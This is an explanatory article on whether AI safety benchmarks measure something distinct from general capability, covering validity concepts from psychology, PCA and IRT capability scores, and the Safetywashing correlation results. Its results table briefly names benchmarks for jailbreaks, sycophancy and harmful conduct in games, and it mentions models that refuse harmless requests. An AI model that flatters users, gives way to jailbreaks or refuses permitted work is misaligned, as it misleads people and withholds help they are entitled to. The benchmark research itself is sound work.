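# How to tell whether a new AI evaluation measures something other than general capability

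## What it means for a test to measure something distinct

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which AI developers and outside researchers run on many models to compare them. Many benchmarks are meant to measure capability, using mathematics problems, science questions or programming tasks. Others are meant to measure safety or reliability, and award points for refusing to help with a crime, for example, or for answering without social prejudice.

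Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on most others. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) compared 96 configurations of leading models (one model at two reasoning settings counts as two configurations) on twelve benchmarks, ranging from academic knowledge to paid professional work. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively. The average correlation was 0.79, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks ranked the configurations identically.

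A new safety benchmark may rank models in much the same order as existing capability benchmarks, in which case a rise in the "safety" score mostly reflects greater capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren and colleagues, 2024) found that many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability, as Desai, Truong and colleagues note in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026). Most of the tools for checking a particular benchmark come from psychology, where researchers spent much of the twentieth century arguing about what intelligence and personality tests measure.

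### Score matrices and correlation

The raw material is a score matrix, a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. Here is a small one, with six invented models, a capability test and two safety tests:

| Model | Capability test | Safety test P | Safety test Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 50 | 71 |
| B | 40 | 46 | 55 |
| C | 50 | 58 | 66 |
| D | 60 | 62 | 60 |
| E | 70 | 60 | 52 |
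| F | 80 | 72 | 74 |

The Pearson correlation measures how closely two columns follow a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i-\bar x)^2 \, \sum (y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

For each model, we subtract the mean capability score (55) from its capability score and the mean P score (58) from its P score, then multiply the two differences. For Model A, this gives (−25) × (−8) = 200. The six products add up to 780, and dividing by the denominator, about 861, gives r = 0.91. The value of r can range from −1 (one column falls in a straight line as the other rises) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1.

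The Spearman correlation replaces every score with its rank and then does the same thing. Without ties it reduces to

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the gap between a model's two ranks and $n$ is the number of models. Test P swaps A with B and D with E relative to the capability test, so the squared gaps add up to 4 and ρ is 0.89. The two measures differ in how they treat distances. If model F had scored 96 on P instead of 72, Pearson would drop to 0.83 and Spearman would stay put, since F was first either way. Benchmarks use all sorts of scales, and ten points near the top of one may be worth far more than ten points near the bottom, which is a good reason to work with ranks, as Desai and colleagues do.

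Test Q has a Pearson correlation of exactly 0 with the capability test and a Spearman correlation of 0.03. The numbers are not enough to show that P is really a capability test and Q is really a safety test.

### Constructs and validity

Kearns (2025) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that people care whether a model can do mathematics, and that a particular list of questions is only a means of estimating this. The attribute being estimated is called the construct. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance", and the same definition can be used for models. Construct validity is the degree to which the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of its construct. It matters most when there is no adequate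 outside measure to check the score against. An employer who uses a block-stacking test to pick factory workers only needs the test to predict good work, but honesty and harmlessness have no such agreed measure.

In an example from Cronbach and Meehl, test X correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. That number is enough to describe how well X predicts sweating. But the claim that X measures proneness to anxiety is open to dispute, because X might equally measure academic ambition. More evidence helps decide between the two interpretations. X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. It hardly correlates with social class or career aims, which counts against ambition.

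Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, made these two sorts of evidence separate requirements. Convergent validity is evidence that tests of the same construct agree with each other. Discriminant validity is evidence that a test does not merely reproduce a test of a different construct, so a test can fail by correlating too highly with a test of something else.

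A classic example of a test that failed to measure something distinct is the "social intelligence" test that R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936 alongside a test of mental alertness. Three of its parts, covering memory for names and faces, sense of humour, and recognising mental states, correlated with each other at only 0.30, 0.23 and 0.31. But sense of humour correlated 0.48 with the alertness test's comprehension part, and recognising mental states correlated 0.47 with its vocabulary part, so the supposed parts of social intelligence had more in common with general intelligence than with one another.

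Campbell and Fiske set no cut-off for how strongly tests of different constructs may correlate. They require a test to correlate more strongly with other tests of its own construct than with tests of different ones. They also want the agreeing tests to use different methods, because a shared method can produce agreement by itself. In one data set they reanalysed, schoolchildren's ratings of their peers' courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, while peer-rated courtesy and courtesy on a word-association test correlated at 0.13. Cronbach and Meehl point out that test-makers first choose items for children's intelligence tests partly because older children do better on them, yet an item that correlated 0.95 with age in a primary school would be suspect. Similarly, a safety test may properly correlate with capability to some extent, but a near-perfect correlation needs explaining.

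Incremental validity sets a more practical standard: does the new score improve the prediction of some outcome beyond what the available scores already give? Sechrest proposed it in 1963, according to Hunsley and Meyer, in *The Incremental Validity of Psychological Testing and Assessment*, and wanted new tests to beat information as cheap as a brief interview or a short case history. The usual method is regression. If two scores correlate with an outcome at $r_1$ and $r_2$, and with each other at $r_{12}$, together they account for this share of the outcome's variance:

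$$R^2 = \frac{r_1^2 + r_2^2 - 2 r_1 r_2 r_{12}}{1 - r_{12}^2}$$

Suppose a capability score correlates 0.60 with how rarely a deployed model causes harm, and so accounts for 36% of the variance in that outcome. A new safety test correlates 0.55 with the same outcome. Together, the two scores still account for 36% of the variance if they correlate 0.90 with each other, but 55% if they correlate 0.20.

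A noisy capability score leaves some capability unmeasured. A second noisy test of the same capability will pick up part of what the first missed, so adding it will improve predictions and make it look like a measure of something new. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) describe this problem in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*. In their simulations, the rate of such false findings sometimes approached 100%, and larger samples made the problem worse.

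### Jangle and jingle

The jangle fallacy, a term from psychology, is mistaking one thing for two because it has two names. *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle* (Wulff and Mata, 2025) gives the example of "grit" and "conscientiousness", either of which may be measured by agreement with the statement "I finish whatever I begin". Treating a safety benchmark as distinct when it only measures general capability is the same mistake.

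The jingle fallacy is the mistake of assuming two things are the same because they share a name. *The jingle fallacy in comprehension tests for reading* describes two standard tests, both labelled "reading comprehension", that correlated at just 0.21 in one study and 0.15 in another. Tests P and Q in the table above have the same problem, since both are called safety tests but their Spearman correlation is only 0.31.

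AI safety benchmarks often use the same name for different measurements. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of safety benchmarks, lists three that report a "safety score". In one, the score records whether the model avoided leaking information. In another, it is an equally weighted measure of personalised safety, and in the third, it is a medically weighted composite. Benchmarks that measure "refusal" differ even more. Some reward a model for refusing harmful requests and others for not refusing harmless ones, so a model that refused everything could rank first on one benchmark and last on another.

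Jangles are easier to catch than jingles because standard tools, such as discriminant tests and factor analysis (which infers unobserved variables from the correlations among tests), detect redundancy. *Beyond redundancy* argues that jingles have had less attention for that reason. The same bias exists in AI evaluation, where correlating a new benchmark with capability is much simpler than telling whether two "robustness" scores measure the same thing.

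### Three questions that people run together

A new safety evaluation raises three separate questions: whether its score just repeats the general capability score, whether it measures one coherent thing, and whether that thing is the safety property it claims to measure. Almost any combination of answers is possible.

A benchmark that awarded points by coin flip would measure nothing, but given enough models, its correlation with capability would be close to zero, so it would pass the discriminant test. The table does not rule out that Test Q is such a benchmark. Ruling this out requires evidence of coherence, meaning that the benchmark gives similar results when run again, or that the two halves of its questions rank the models similarly.

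A benchmark can give consistent scores without measuring what its name says. One made up only of harmful requests may give very stable scores, unrelated to capability, and still mostly pick out models that refuse too much. A benchmark named for something else may also be measuring capability. BBQ is a question-answering benchmark for social bias, and developers often report its accuracy score as their only bias result when they release a model. Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that the ranking by BBQ accuracy agreed more closely with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks.

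A test can correlate highly with general capability and still measure what its label claims. For example, scores on a test of whether models notice dangerous combinations of medicines should rise with medical knowledge. The test could be a valid measure of a skill that keeps patients safe, yet add little information beyond a capability score.

The label is the hardest of the three to check, partly because "safety" is not one property. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes safety scores as a proxy of a proxy, because researchers turn an abstract property into a set of prompts and then reduce the model's replies to a number. Of the benchmarks it surveyed, 68% tested models in isolated single exchanges, which are very different from how people use these systems where safety matters.

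### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Part of the confusion comes from mixing up two kinds of construct. A capability is what a model is able to do, while a propensity is what it tends to do, in the wording of *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026). For example, a model might be excellent at assigning staff to tasks and still give the best tasks to younger men. This bias is a propensity, because the model is able to find a good allocation but tends not to choose it.

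Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the distinction a mathematical form. They start from item response theory (IRT), a family of models that place test-takers' ability and the difficulty of test questions on one scale. In a standard version the chance of success is

$$P = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big)$$

where θ is the model's ability, b the difficulty of the question, a the sharpness of the change from failure to success, and σ an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. More ability always helps. For a propensity they multiply two such curves, one rising and one falling:

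$$P = A\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u - \theta)\big)$$

Now θ is the strength of the tendency, and success is likely only when θ is between a lower limit $b_l$ and an upper limit $b_u$. The factor A scales the peak probability to 1. Suppose a model biased toward red has to pick the pot with more money in it. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, a slight bias is enough to make the model fail. If the blue pot holds $200, the model can have a much stronger bias and still choose correctly. Without the upper limit, the formula reduces to the ordinary capability model.

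If this picture is right, a safety score is most likely to be distinct from capability when it measures propensities, since nothing in the formula makes a more able model more or less cautious. But when the questions are hard, a model may fail for lack of skill, and its score then mixes propensity with capability. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore wrote easy questions, and found that propensity and capability estimates together predicted performance better than either did alone. They report that the gain came from one propensity, the tendency to answer beyond one's knowledge, on benchmarks where half the questions had no answer in the passage supplied.

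Writing such questions is still inexact. Romero and colleagues had one language model generate items for 28 propensities. Each item had an intended range of tendency for which a given answer was correct. A second model, which did not see the range, identified it exactly for 30.5% of items and to within one step at both ends for 83.2%.

### How often anyone checks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) has the best count of how benchmark builders handle validity. The review began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model screened out most of those. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then read the remaining papers and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

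Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offered any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure, even counting those that merely suggested their design captured users' intentions better. Most papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, often in alignment benchmarks with targets such as "harmlessness". Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

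These figures are somewhat uncertain because most papers had a single primary reviewer, and when two people reviewed the same paper, their agreement was moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The review also excludes benchmarks that companies release outside conferences, and those could be better or worse.

Of the papers, 35.2% compared their benchmark with others for similar phenomena, which bears on convergent validity. To find out whether a benchmark measures something other than general capability, its builders would also have to compare it with tests of different phenomena, and for that they need a sound measure of general capability.

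## Building a general capability score

Comparing a safety benchmark with general capability requires one capability score per model. Researchers can't measure this score directly, so they compute it from a matrix of the models' scores on capability benchmarks.

A simpler alternative is to use one trusted benchmark. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, did this for image classifiers, using accuracy on ImageNet, a standard picture-labelling test. For language models, a combination of benchmarks seems to work better. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used benchmark scores to predict models' time horizons (the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate). Their combined score accounted for 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with 75% for GPQA Diamond, a hard science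 test, and a median of 62% across 18 single benchmarks. A few single benchmarks beat the combination, including the mathematics test FrontierMath at 97%, but the FrontierMath result was based on only about ten models.

### The plain average

Averaging raw scores works badly because benchmarks spread models out by different amounts. If models range from 10% to 90% on one test and from 80% to 90% on another, the first will largely determine the ranking. The usual fix is to standardise each benchmark's scores by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. The capability test in the earlier table of six invented models has a mean of 55 and a standard deviation of 17.1, so model F's score of 80 becomes (80 − 55) / 17.1 = 1.46. A model's capability score is then the average of its standardised scores.

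Averaging benchmark scores is the common default, as *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* (2023) notes. Giving every benchmark equal weight is still a choice, just as hand-picking the weights is in a commercial index like Artificial Analysis's.

Standardised scores are also misleading when models have taken different tests. Suppose only the strongest models have attempted a very hard benchmark. A model with an average score in that group gets a standardised score of 0, and so does a mediocre model with an average score on an easy benchmark that every model took.

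### The first principal component

Principal component analysis (PCA) takes the weights from the data. Ren and colleagues applied it to twelve capability benchmarks, covering such things as common sense, school mathematics and medical knowledge. They standardised each column, which turns every model into a point in a twelve-dimensional space. They then found the direction along which the points spread out most, called the first principal component. This direction is a list of twelve weights, $w_1$ to $w_{12}$, whose squares add up to 1. To project a model onto it, multiply each of the model's standardised scores by the matching weight and add up the results:

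$$\text{capability}_i = \sum_j w_j z_{ij}$$

where $z_{ij}$ is model i's standardised score on benchmark j.

Among the 26 chat models in the study, Mixtral 8x22B Instruct scored 4.85, Llama-2 7B Chat −1.86 and Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat −7.56. Zero is the average score of those 26 models, so adding a model to the set changes every model's score.

The component captured 70.8% of the variance for chat models and 78.3% for the 27 base models (models without the later training that makes them follow instructions). The chat figure sounds like a discovery about AI, but it follows almost entirely from the average correlation between the benchmarks. The variance of a weighted sum of standardised columns is $\sum_i\sum_j w_i w_j r_{ij}$. If every pair of benchmarks has the same correlation r, this becomes

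$$(1-r) + r\Big(\sum_j w_j\Big)^2$$

because the squared weights add up to 1. For positive r, the expression is largest when all b weights equal $1/\sqrt{b}$. The squared sum is then b, and the variance along the component is 1 + (b − 1)r. Since b standardised columns have a total variance of b, the component's share is

$$\frac{1+(b-1)r}{b}$$

Ren and colleagues report a mean correlation of 0.675 between their benchmarks for chat models. With b = 12, the formula gives 8.425 / 12, or 70.2%.

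Real correlations are unequal, but equal weights still capture 70.2% of the variance if the mean Pearson correlation is 0.675. PCA's fitted weights therefore gained only about half a percentage point over the plain average. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports similarly even weights on a different collection of benchmarks. The twelve benchmarks that count most all have positive weights, ranging only from 0.19 to 0.30. When a suite's benchmarks all correlate about equally, it hardly matters whether one uses PCA or a plain average.

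The share also depends on the number of benchmarks. With a correlation of 0.675 between benchmarks, the share is 78% with three benchmarks and 68% with fifty, so comparing shares between suites of different sizes is misleading.

PCA users differ on whether to standardise scores. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) centred its columns but did not rescale them, since most of the metrics already ran from 0 to 1. That is defensible, but a benchmark with a standard deviation of 20 points then contributes sixteen times as much variance as one with a standard deviation of 5, so the component tends to give it more weight.

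A general capability score doesn't explain why benchmark scores rise together. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on all the benchmarks. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers pay to improve all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. In the contingent world, a safety benchmark could correlate with the capability score only because well-funded developers also spend money on safety.

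### Filling the gaps

PCA requires a score for every model on every benchmark, but most cells in public score matrices are empty. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, compiled a matrix of 188 models and 316 benchmarks with 7.6% of the cells filled. They merged near-duplicates and dropped the sparsest rows and columns, which left 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with 23.3% of the cells filled. A stricter cut would have left a 53 by 53 matrix that was still less than half full. The gaps are also not random, because popular models get tested on popular benchmarks.

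There are several ways to fill in missing scores. *Observational Scaling Laws* first fills each empty cell with its column mean. It then runs PCA, replaces the filled-in values with the ones the first component predicts, and repeats until they stop changing. Epoch AI's PCA instead applies a logit transformation, $\log(p/(1-p))$, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%, and then fills each gap using scores from the five most similar models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested their own method by hiding known scores, and its median error was 4.6 points.

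An error of that size is fine for a rough capability score. But values filled in from the first component fit that component perfectly, so a matrix with many of them makes the models look more one-dimensional than they are. Filling gaps in a safety benchmark's column this way would be a serious mistake, because it would create the correlation with capability that the test is supposed to detect.

### Item response theory and the Epoch Capabilities Index

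Ho and colleagues avoid filling gaps by using the standard formula of item response theory (IRT) from the previous section. IRT normally works on individual questions, but they treat each whole benchmark as if it were one question with a score between 0 and 1:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

$C_m$ is the capability of model m, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark b, and $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope (the sharpness in the earlier formula). σ is the logistic function, so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

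A general capability score makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. Suppose all slopes are 1, and model X scores 73% on an easy benchmark while model Y scores 73% on a hard one. On the logistic curve, a score of 73% puts a model's capability one unit above the benchmark's difficulty. A third model, Z, scored 88% on the easy benchmark, two units above its difficulty, and 27% on the hard one, one unit below. The hard benchmark must therefore be three units harder than the easy one, and Y must be three units more capable than X despite their identical scores.

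In practice the slopes are unknown too, so one linking model is not enough. Ho and colleagues kept only models with scores on more than three benchmarks. That gave them 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible total. They searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimised the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on large values.

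The formula doesn't determine the scale's zero point or unit. Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving every slope. Ho and colleagues set both the zero point and the unit by giving WinoGrande, an old common-sense benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the version of this method that Epoch AI keeps up to date. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing the scores of two models instead, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In September 2026 the index covered 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Before fitting, Epoch AI rescales scores so that random guessing counts as 0, which turns 40% on a four-option test into 20%. It also corrects for known errors in a benchmark's answers. If a model has several settings, such as different levels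 of reasoning effort, Epoch AI uses its best score on each benchmark.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives WeirdML and ARC-AGI the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI's steeper slope makes it better at separating models near its difficulty, but of little use for separating models further away.

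The current index uses a Bayesian fit instead of least squares. It starts with very wide ranges for capability and difficulty, then narrows them to the values that make the observed scores likely. The fit gives each benchmark its own noise level, with less noise near 0% and 100%, where scores have little room to vary. The published ECI is the mean of a model's remaining range, with an interval that should contain the true value 90% of the time if the fit's assumptions hold. The two anchor models have no interval because their values are fixed by definition, and other models' uncertainty is relative to them. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to get an ECI.

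An IRT fit ignores missing scores. That works if a score's absence is unrelated to how high it would have been, which is doubtful when developers choose what to publish. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may cherry-pick, and tries to reduce the problem by including its own test runs and results from independent leaderboards, which report both good and bad results.

### The choice of benchmarks

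With all three methods, the score depends on which benchmarks were chosen. For example, a suite might have two mathematics tests that correlate 0.8 with each other and 0.5 with a single coding test. A plain average gives mathematics two-thirds of the weight. The first principal component has weights of 0.61, 0.61 and 0.50, so mathematics gets 71%, because PCA gives extra weight to tests that overlap. Each additional mathematics test would further increase the share of mathematics in the "general" score.

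IRT has this problem too. Ho and colleagues point out that their fit would in effect count a benchmark twice if someone arbitrarily split it into two halves of similar difficulty. Zeng and Papailiopoulos handle variants by keeping one column per family of benchmarks. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) keeps the variants but divides each one's weight by the square root of the number in its family, so four identical columns at half weight have the same effect on PCA as one column at full weight.

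Ho and colleagues tested how much the choice of benchmarks matters by dropping random sets of them 100 times and refitting. The median estimate of the best models' rate of improvement was 0.54 units a year, compared with 0.55 when all benchmarks were included, and 95% of the estimates fell between 0.43 and 0.64. They also compared benchmarks whose results big developers publish with benchmarks that those developers ignore. Models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the published ones, roughly a fifth of a year's progress, but that difference was within the range that random splits of the benchmarks produce.

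These checks give more confidence in overall trends than in individual models' scores. In the same data, Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, than their capability scores predicted, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Their capability scores would therefore rise if more coding tests were included and fall if more image tests were. This matters to a safety researcher comparing two dozen models, because the choice of tests can change how the models rank.

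The capability score also has to exclude the benchmark being tested. Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, but a median of 0.90 between the ECI and the benchmarks that go into it. Some of that gap is expected because a combined score is less noisy than any single benchmark, and some of it comes from correlating each benchmark with a total that includes it. Ren and colleagues avoid the problem by building their component from capability benchmarks alone. Anyone using the ECI should check which benchmarks it includes. Cybench and ExploitBench are among them, so a new test of dangerous hacking skills would be compared partly with tests of similar skills.

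### Lewis's objection to the scale

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so in theory a jump from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Gregory Lewis argues in an August 2026 essay, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, that neither the ECI nor any other current measure of AI capability can support such a claim. He thinks that the order of the models may be roughly right, but that the distances between them come from the assumptions behind the scale.

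The ECI's most important assumption is that benchmark scores rise with capability along a logistic curve. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, going from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of capability and going from 50% to 88% counts as two, purely because of the curve's shape. Other shapes fit about as well. When Ho and colleagues replaced the curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, the share of variance explained went from 86.4% to 86.8%.

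If every benchmark's curve has the same shape, the data determine the distances between models. But Lewis sees no good reason to believe that all benchmarks share a shape. Without that assumption, one could apply any increasing function to every capability $C$, adjust each benchmark's curve to compensate, and get exactly the same predicted scores. This would keep the models in the same order but change the distances between them.

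He adds that even a perfect scale of success on benchmark questions would not be a scale of capability. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than a friend who gets 4, but not 50% better.

Ho and colleagues estimated that capability rose by about 0.6 units from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and by about 1 unit from GPT-4 to GPT-5, although many people had found the later step less impressive. They suggest that the many releases in between made the later step less noticeable, or that there is too little data on early models. Lewis attributes the relative size of the steps mostly to the modelling assumptions, in which case the mismatch with people's impressions may not need explaining.

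He similarly suspects that the ECI's apparent acceleration in 2024 may reflect a change in the benchmarks. Many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared around then, just as developers began releasing models trained to reason at length, so the index may have shifted towards what the new models were good at. In the version he examined, which predates the Bayesian fit, benchmarks from 2024 onwards had slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones. He calls this evidence far from conclusive, since real acceleration could produce the same pattern.

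The argument about distances seems right in principle, though Lewis himself says the choice of curve makes a fairly minor difference overall. ECI values correlate about 0.97 with their own ranks, so most graphs would look much the same using only the ranks.

Stretching or squeezing the capability scale affects some tests of distinctness, depending on the statistic they use. Spearman correlations don't change, because the ranks stay the same. This includes the capabilities correlation that Ren and colleagues use, which is the rank correlation between a safety benchmark and the capability score. Pearson correlations do change, as do the results of any method that subtracts a linear effect of capability, including the usual forms of partial correlation and incremental validity.

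If five models have capability scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and safety scores of 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25, capability completely determines safety, and the Spearman correlation is 1. But the safety scores differ from the best-fitting straight line by 2, −1, −2, −1 and 2. An analyst who relied on that line would wrongly conclude that the weakest and strongest models are safer than their capability explains. Squaring the capability scores keeps the models in the same order and lets a straight line fit the safety scores exactly.

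Using ranks does not help when the order of the models is uncertain. The ten most capable models in Ho and colleagues' data were within about 0.2 units of each other, or about four months of progress at the paper's estimated rate. With scores this close, adding a few coding benchmarks could reorder the top models, which would change a rank correlation computed only on them.

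## Correlating safety benchmarks with capability

Once every model has a capability score, the simplest check on a safety benchmark is whether it ranks the models in the same order. Ren and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, ran this check on dozens of safety benchmarks in 2024. They were worried about safetywashing, or presenting a gain in general capability as a gain in safety.

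### How the study worked

The capability score was the first principal component of twelve capability benchmarks. Ren and colleagues ran the safety benchmarks on the same models and converted the scores where needed so that higher always meant safer. For example, they replaced the share of attacks that succeed with the share that fail. They then computed each benchmark's capabilities correlation (its rank correlation with the capability score). They report it as a percentage, so 82.2% means a correlation of 0.82.

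The researchers analysed 27 base models and 26 chat models separately, because chat models' extra training might change how safety correlates with capability. All the models had downloadable weights, and they came from eight families, including Llama, Qwen and Mistral. Most closed models were left out because many of the tests need the probability a model gives to each possible answer, which is hard to obtain for them. When the researchers added GPT-4o to the capability ranking, it ranked clearly ahead of the rest, so even in 2024 the results covered models some way behind the best.

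A parallel check replaces the capability score with the amount of computation used in training. Where developers had not published this figure, Ren and colleagues estimated it as 6 × parameters × training tokens (the word fragments a model learns from). A model with 7 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens would have used about 8.4 × 10²² operations. This measure doesn't require choosing a set of capability benchmarks, but it is not very independent of the capability score, since the two correlate at 0.965 for base models.

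Ren and colleagues treat any correlation below 0.40 as low. They offer two comparisons for judging what counts as high. Maths scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams meant to measure similar things, correlate at 0.815, and the average correlation among the capability benchmarks is 0.675.

The 0.675 needs some care, because it is a correlation between two single benchmarks. The capabilities correlation compares one benchmark with a combination of twelve, which tends to give higher values. Suppose $b$ benchmarks all correlate $r$ with each other, and a further benchmark also correlates $r$ with each of them. Its correlation with their average is then

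$$\frac{br}{\sqrt{b + b(b-1)r}}$$

With b = 12 and r = 0.675, this comes to 0.81, though the result is only approximate here because the formula is for Pearson correlations. An ordinary capability benchmark left out of the composite should therefore correlate with it at about 0.81, so a safety benchmark at 0.68 is already somewhat more distinct from general capability.

### Results by area

The table gives some of the main results, in order of the correlation among chat models.

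| Benchmark | What it tests | Chat models | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions about long passages | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| ETHICS | Everyday moral judgements | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| ANLI | Reasoning about sentences chosen to fool older models | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation, graded by a language model | 0.79 | 0.64 |
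| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| BBQ, clear context | Social bias where the text contains the answer | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users' votes between two models' replies | 0.62 | – |
| Discrim-Eval | Discrimination in decisions such as loans | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Preference for stereotyped sentences | 0.29 | −0.32 |
| GCG | Jailbreaks found by automated search over text | −0.28 | −0.62 |
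| Human jailbreaks | Jailbreaks that people have written | −0.31 | −0.79 |
| BBQ, ambiguous context | Social bias where the text leaves the answer open | −0.37 | 0.31 |
| TAP | Jailbreaks that another language model writes | −0.43 | −0.79 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful conduct in text adventure games | −0.50 | −0.48 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 | −0.66 |
| WMDP, chemistry | Lack of hazardous knowledge | −0.81 | −0.91 |
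| WMDP, cybersecurity | Lack of hazardous knowledge | −0.86 | −0.88 |
| WMDP, biology | Lack of hazardous knowledge | −0.88 | −0.93 |

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a set of questions whose answers could help someone build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Models get a higher safety score when they answer more of these questions wrong.

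The benchmarks at the top and bottom of the table had nearly the same correlation with training compute as with capability. At the top, the correlation with compute was 0.82 for ETHICS and 0.83 for TruthfulQA. The two correlations differed more in the middle of the table, where the correlation for CrowS-Pairs was 0.29 with capability and 0.03 with compute, and for MACHIAVELLI it was −0.50 with capability and −0.32 with compute.

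Benchmarks from the same research area often differed widely in how they correlated with capability. Robustness is the clearest case. ANLI correlated with capability at 0.82 and AdvGLUE, which uses typos and paraphrases to mislead models, at 0.66, while resistance to jailbreaks correlated negatively. Among image classifiers, accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that are hard to classify, correlated at 0.98 with accuracy on ordinary photographs, while resistance to tiny computed changes in the pixels correlated at −0.42.

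AdvGLUE adds typos and paraphrases to an older benchmark, GLUE, to test robustness, so GLUE can serve as a control. The matching parts of GLUE had a 0.62 correlation with capability, and the alterations did not change that correlation. Few safety benchmarks have an unaltered version for comparison, and it would be worth building one where possible.

A benchmark's correlation with capability can depend as much on the scoring rule as on the questions. Among chat models, the multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA correlates at 0.81 with capability. When models write their own answers and GPT-4o judges them, the truthfulness score correlates at only 0.33, perhaps because "I have no comment" counts as truthful. Multiplying the truthfulness score by an informativeness score raises the correlation to 0.73. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found a similar gap on R-Judge,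 which asks models to spot unsafe behaviour in records of AI agents at work. The benchmark's headline score had a rank correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, but the share of harmless records that a model correctly passed had a rank correlation of only 0.16. Calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, also looks distinct from capability or redundant with it depending on the formula used to score it.

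Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks correlate highly with capability, but that share depends on which benchmarks count as safety benchmarks. Their list includes GPQA and QuALITY because researchers use them to study scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. GPQA is a graduate science exam, so its correlation with capability is unsurprising, and Ren and colleagues count it among the capability benchmarks in the version of the study published at NeurIPS. The broader finding doesn't depend on those two benchmarks. Desai and colleagues reached a compatible finding in 2026, that safety benchmarks often correlate more with capability benchmarks than with each other.

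### What a high correlation means

The 0.82 correlation between ETHICS and capability fits each of the explanations raised earlier. The benchmark may be a reasoning test with moral vocabulary, capable models may really be better at recognising moral considerations, or their developers may also spend more on safety.

Ren and colleagues think the difference between the first two hardly matters for deciding what to work on. They draw on "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay in which the computer scientist Rich Sutton observed that AI methods that exploit growing computing power have repeatedly overtaken methods that get more out of a fixed amount. They argue that if a safety property improves whenever models get more capable, ordinary development will deliver it, and safety researchers should spend their time on problems that scaling will leave unsolved. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*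 (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a summary that some of the team posted online, makes this its main message.

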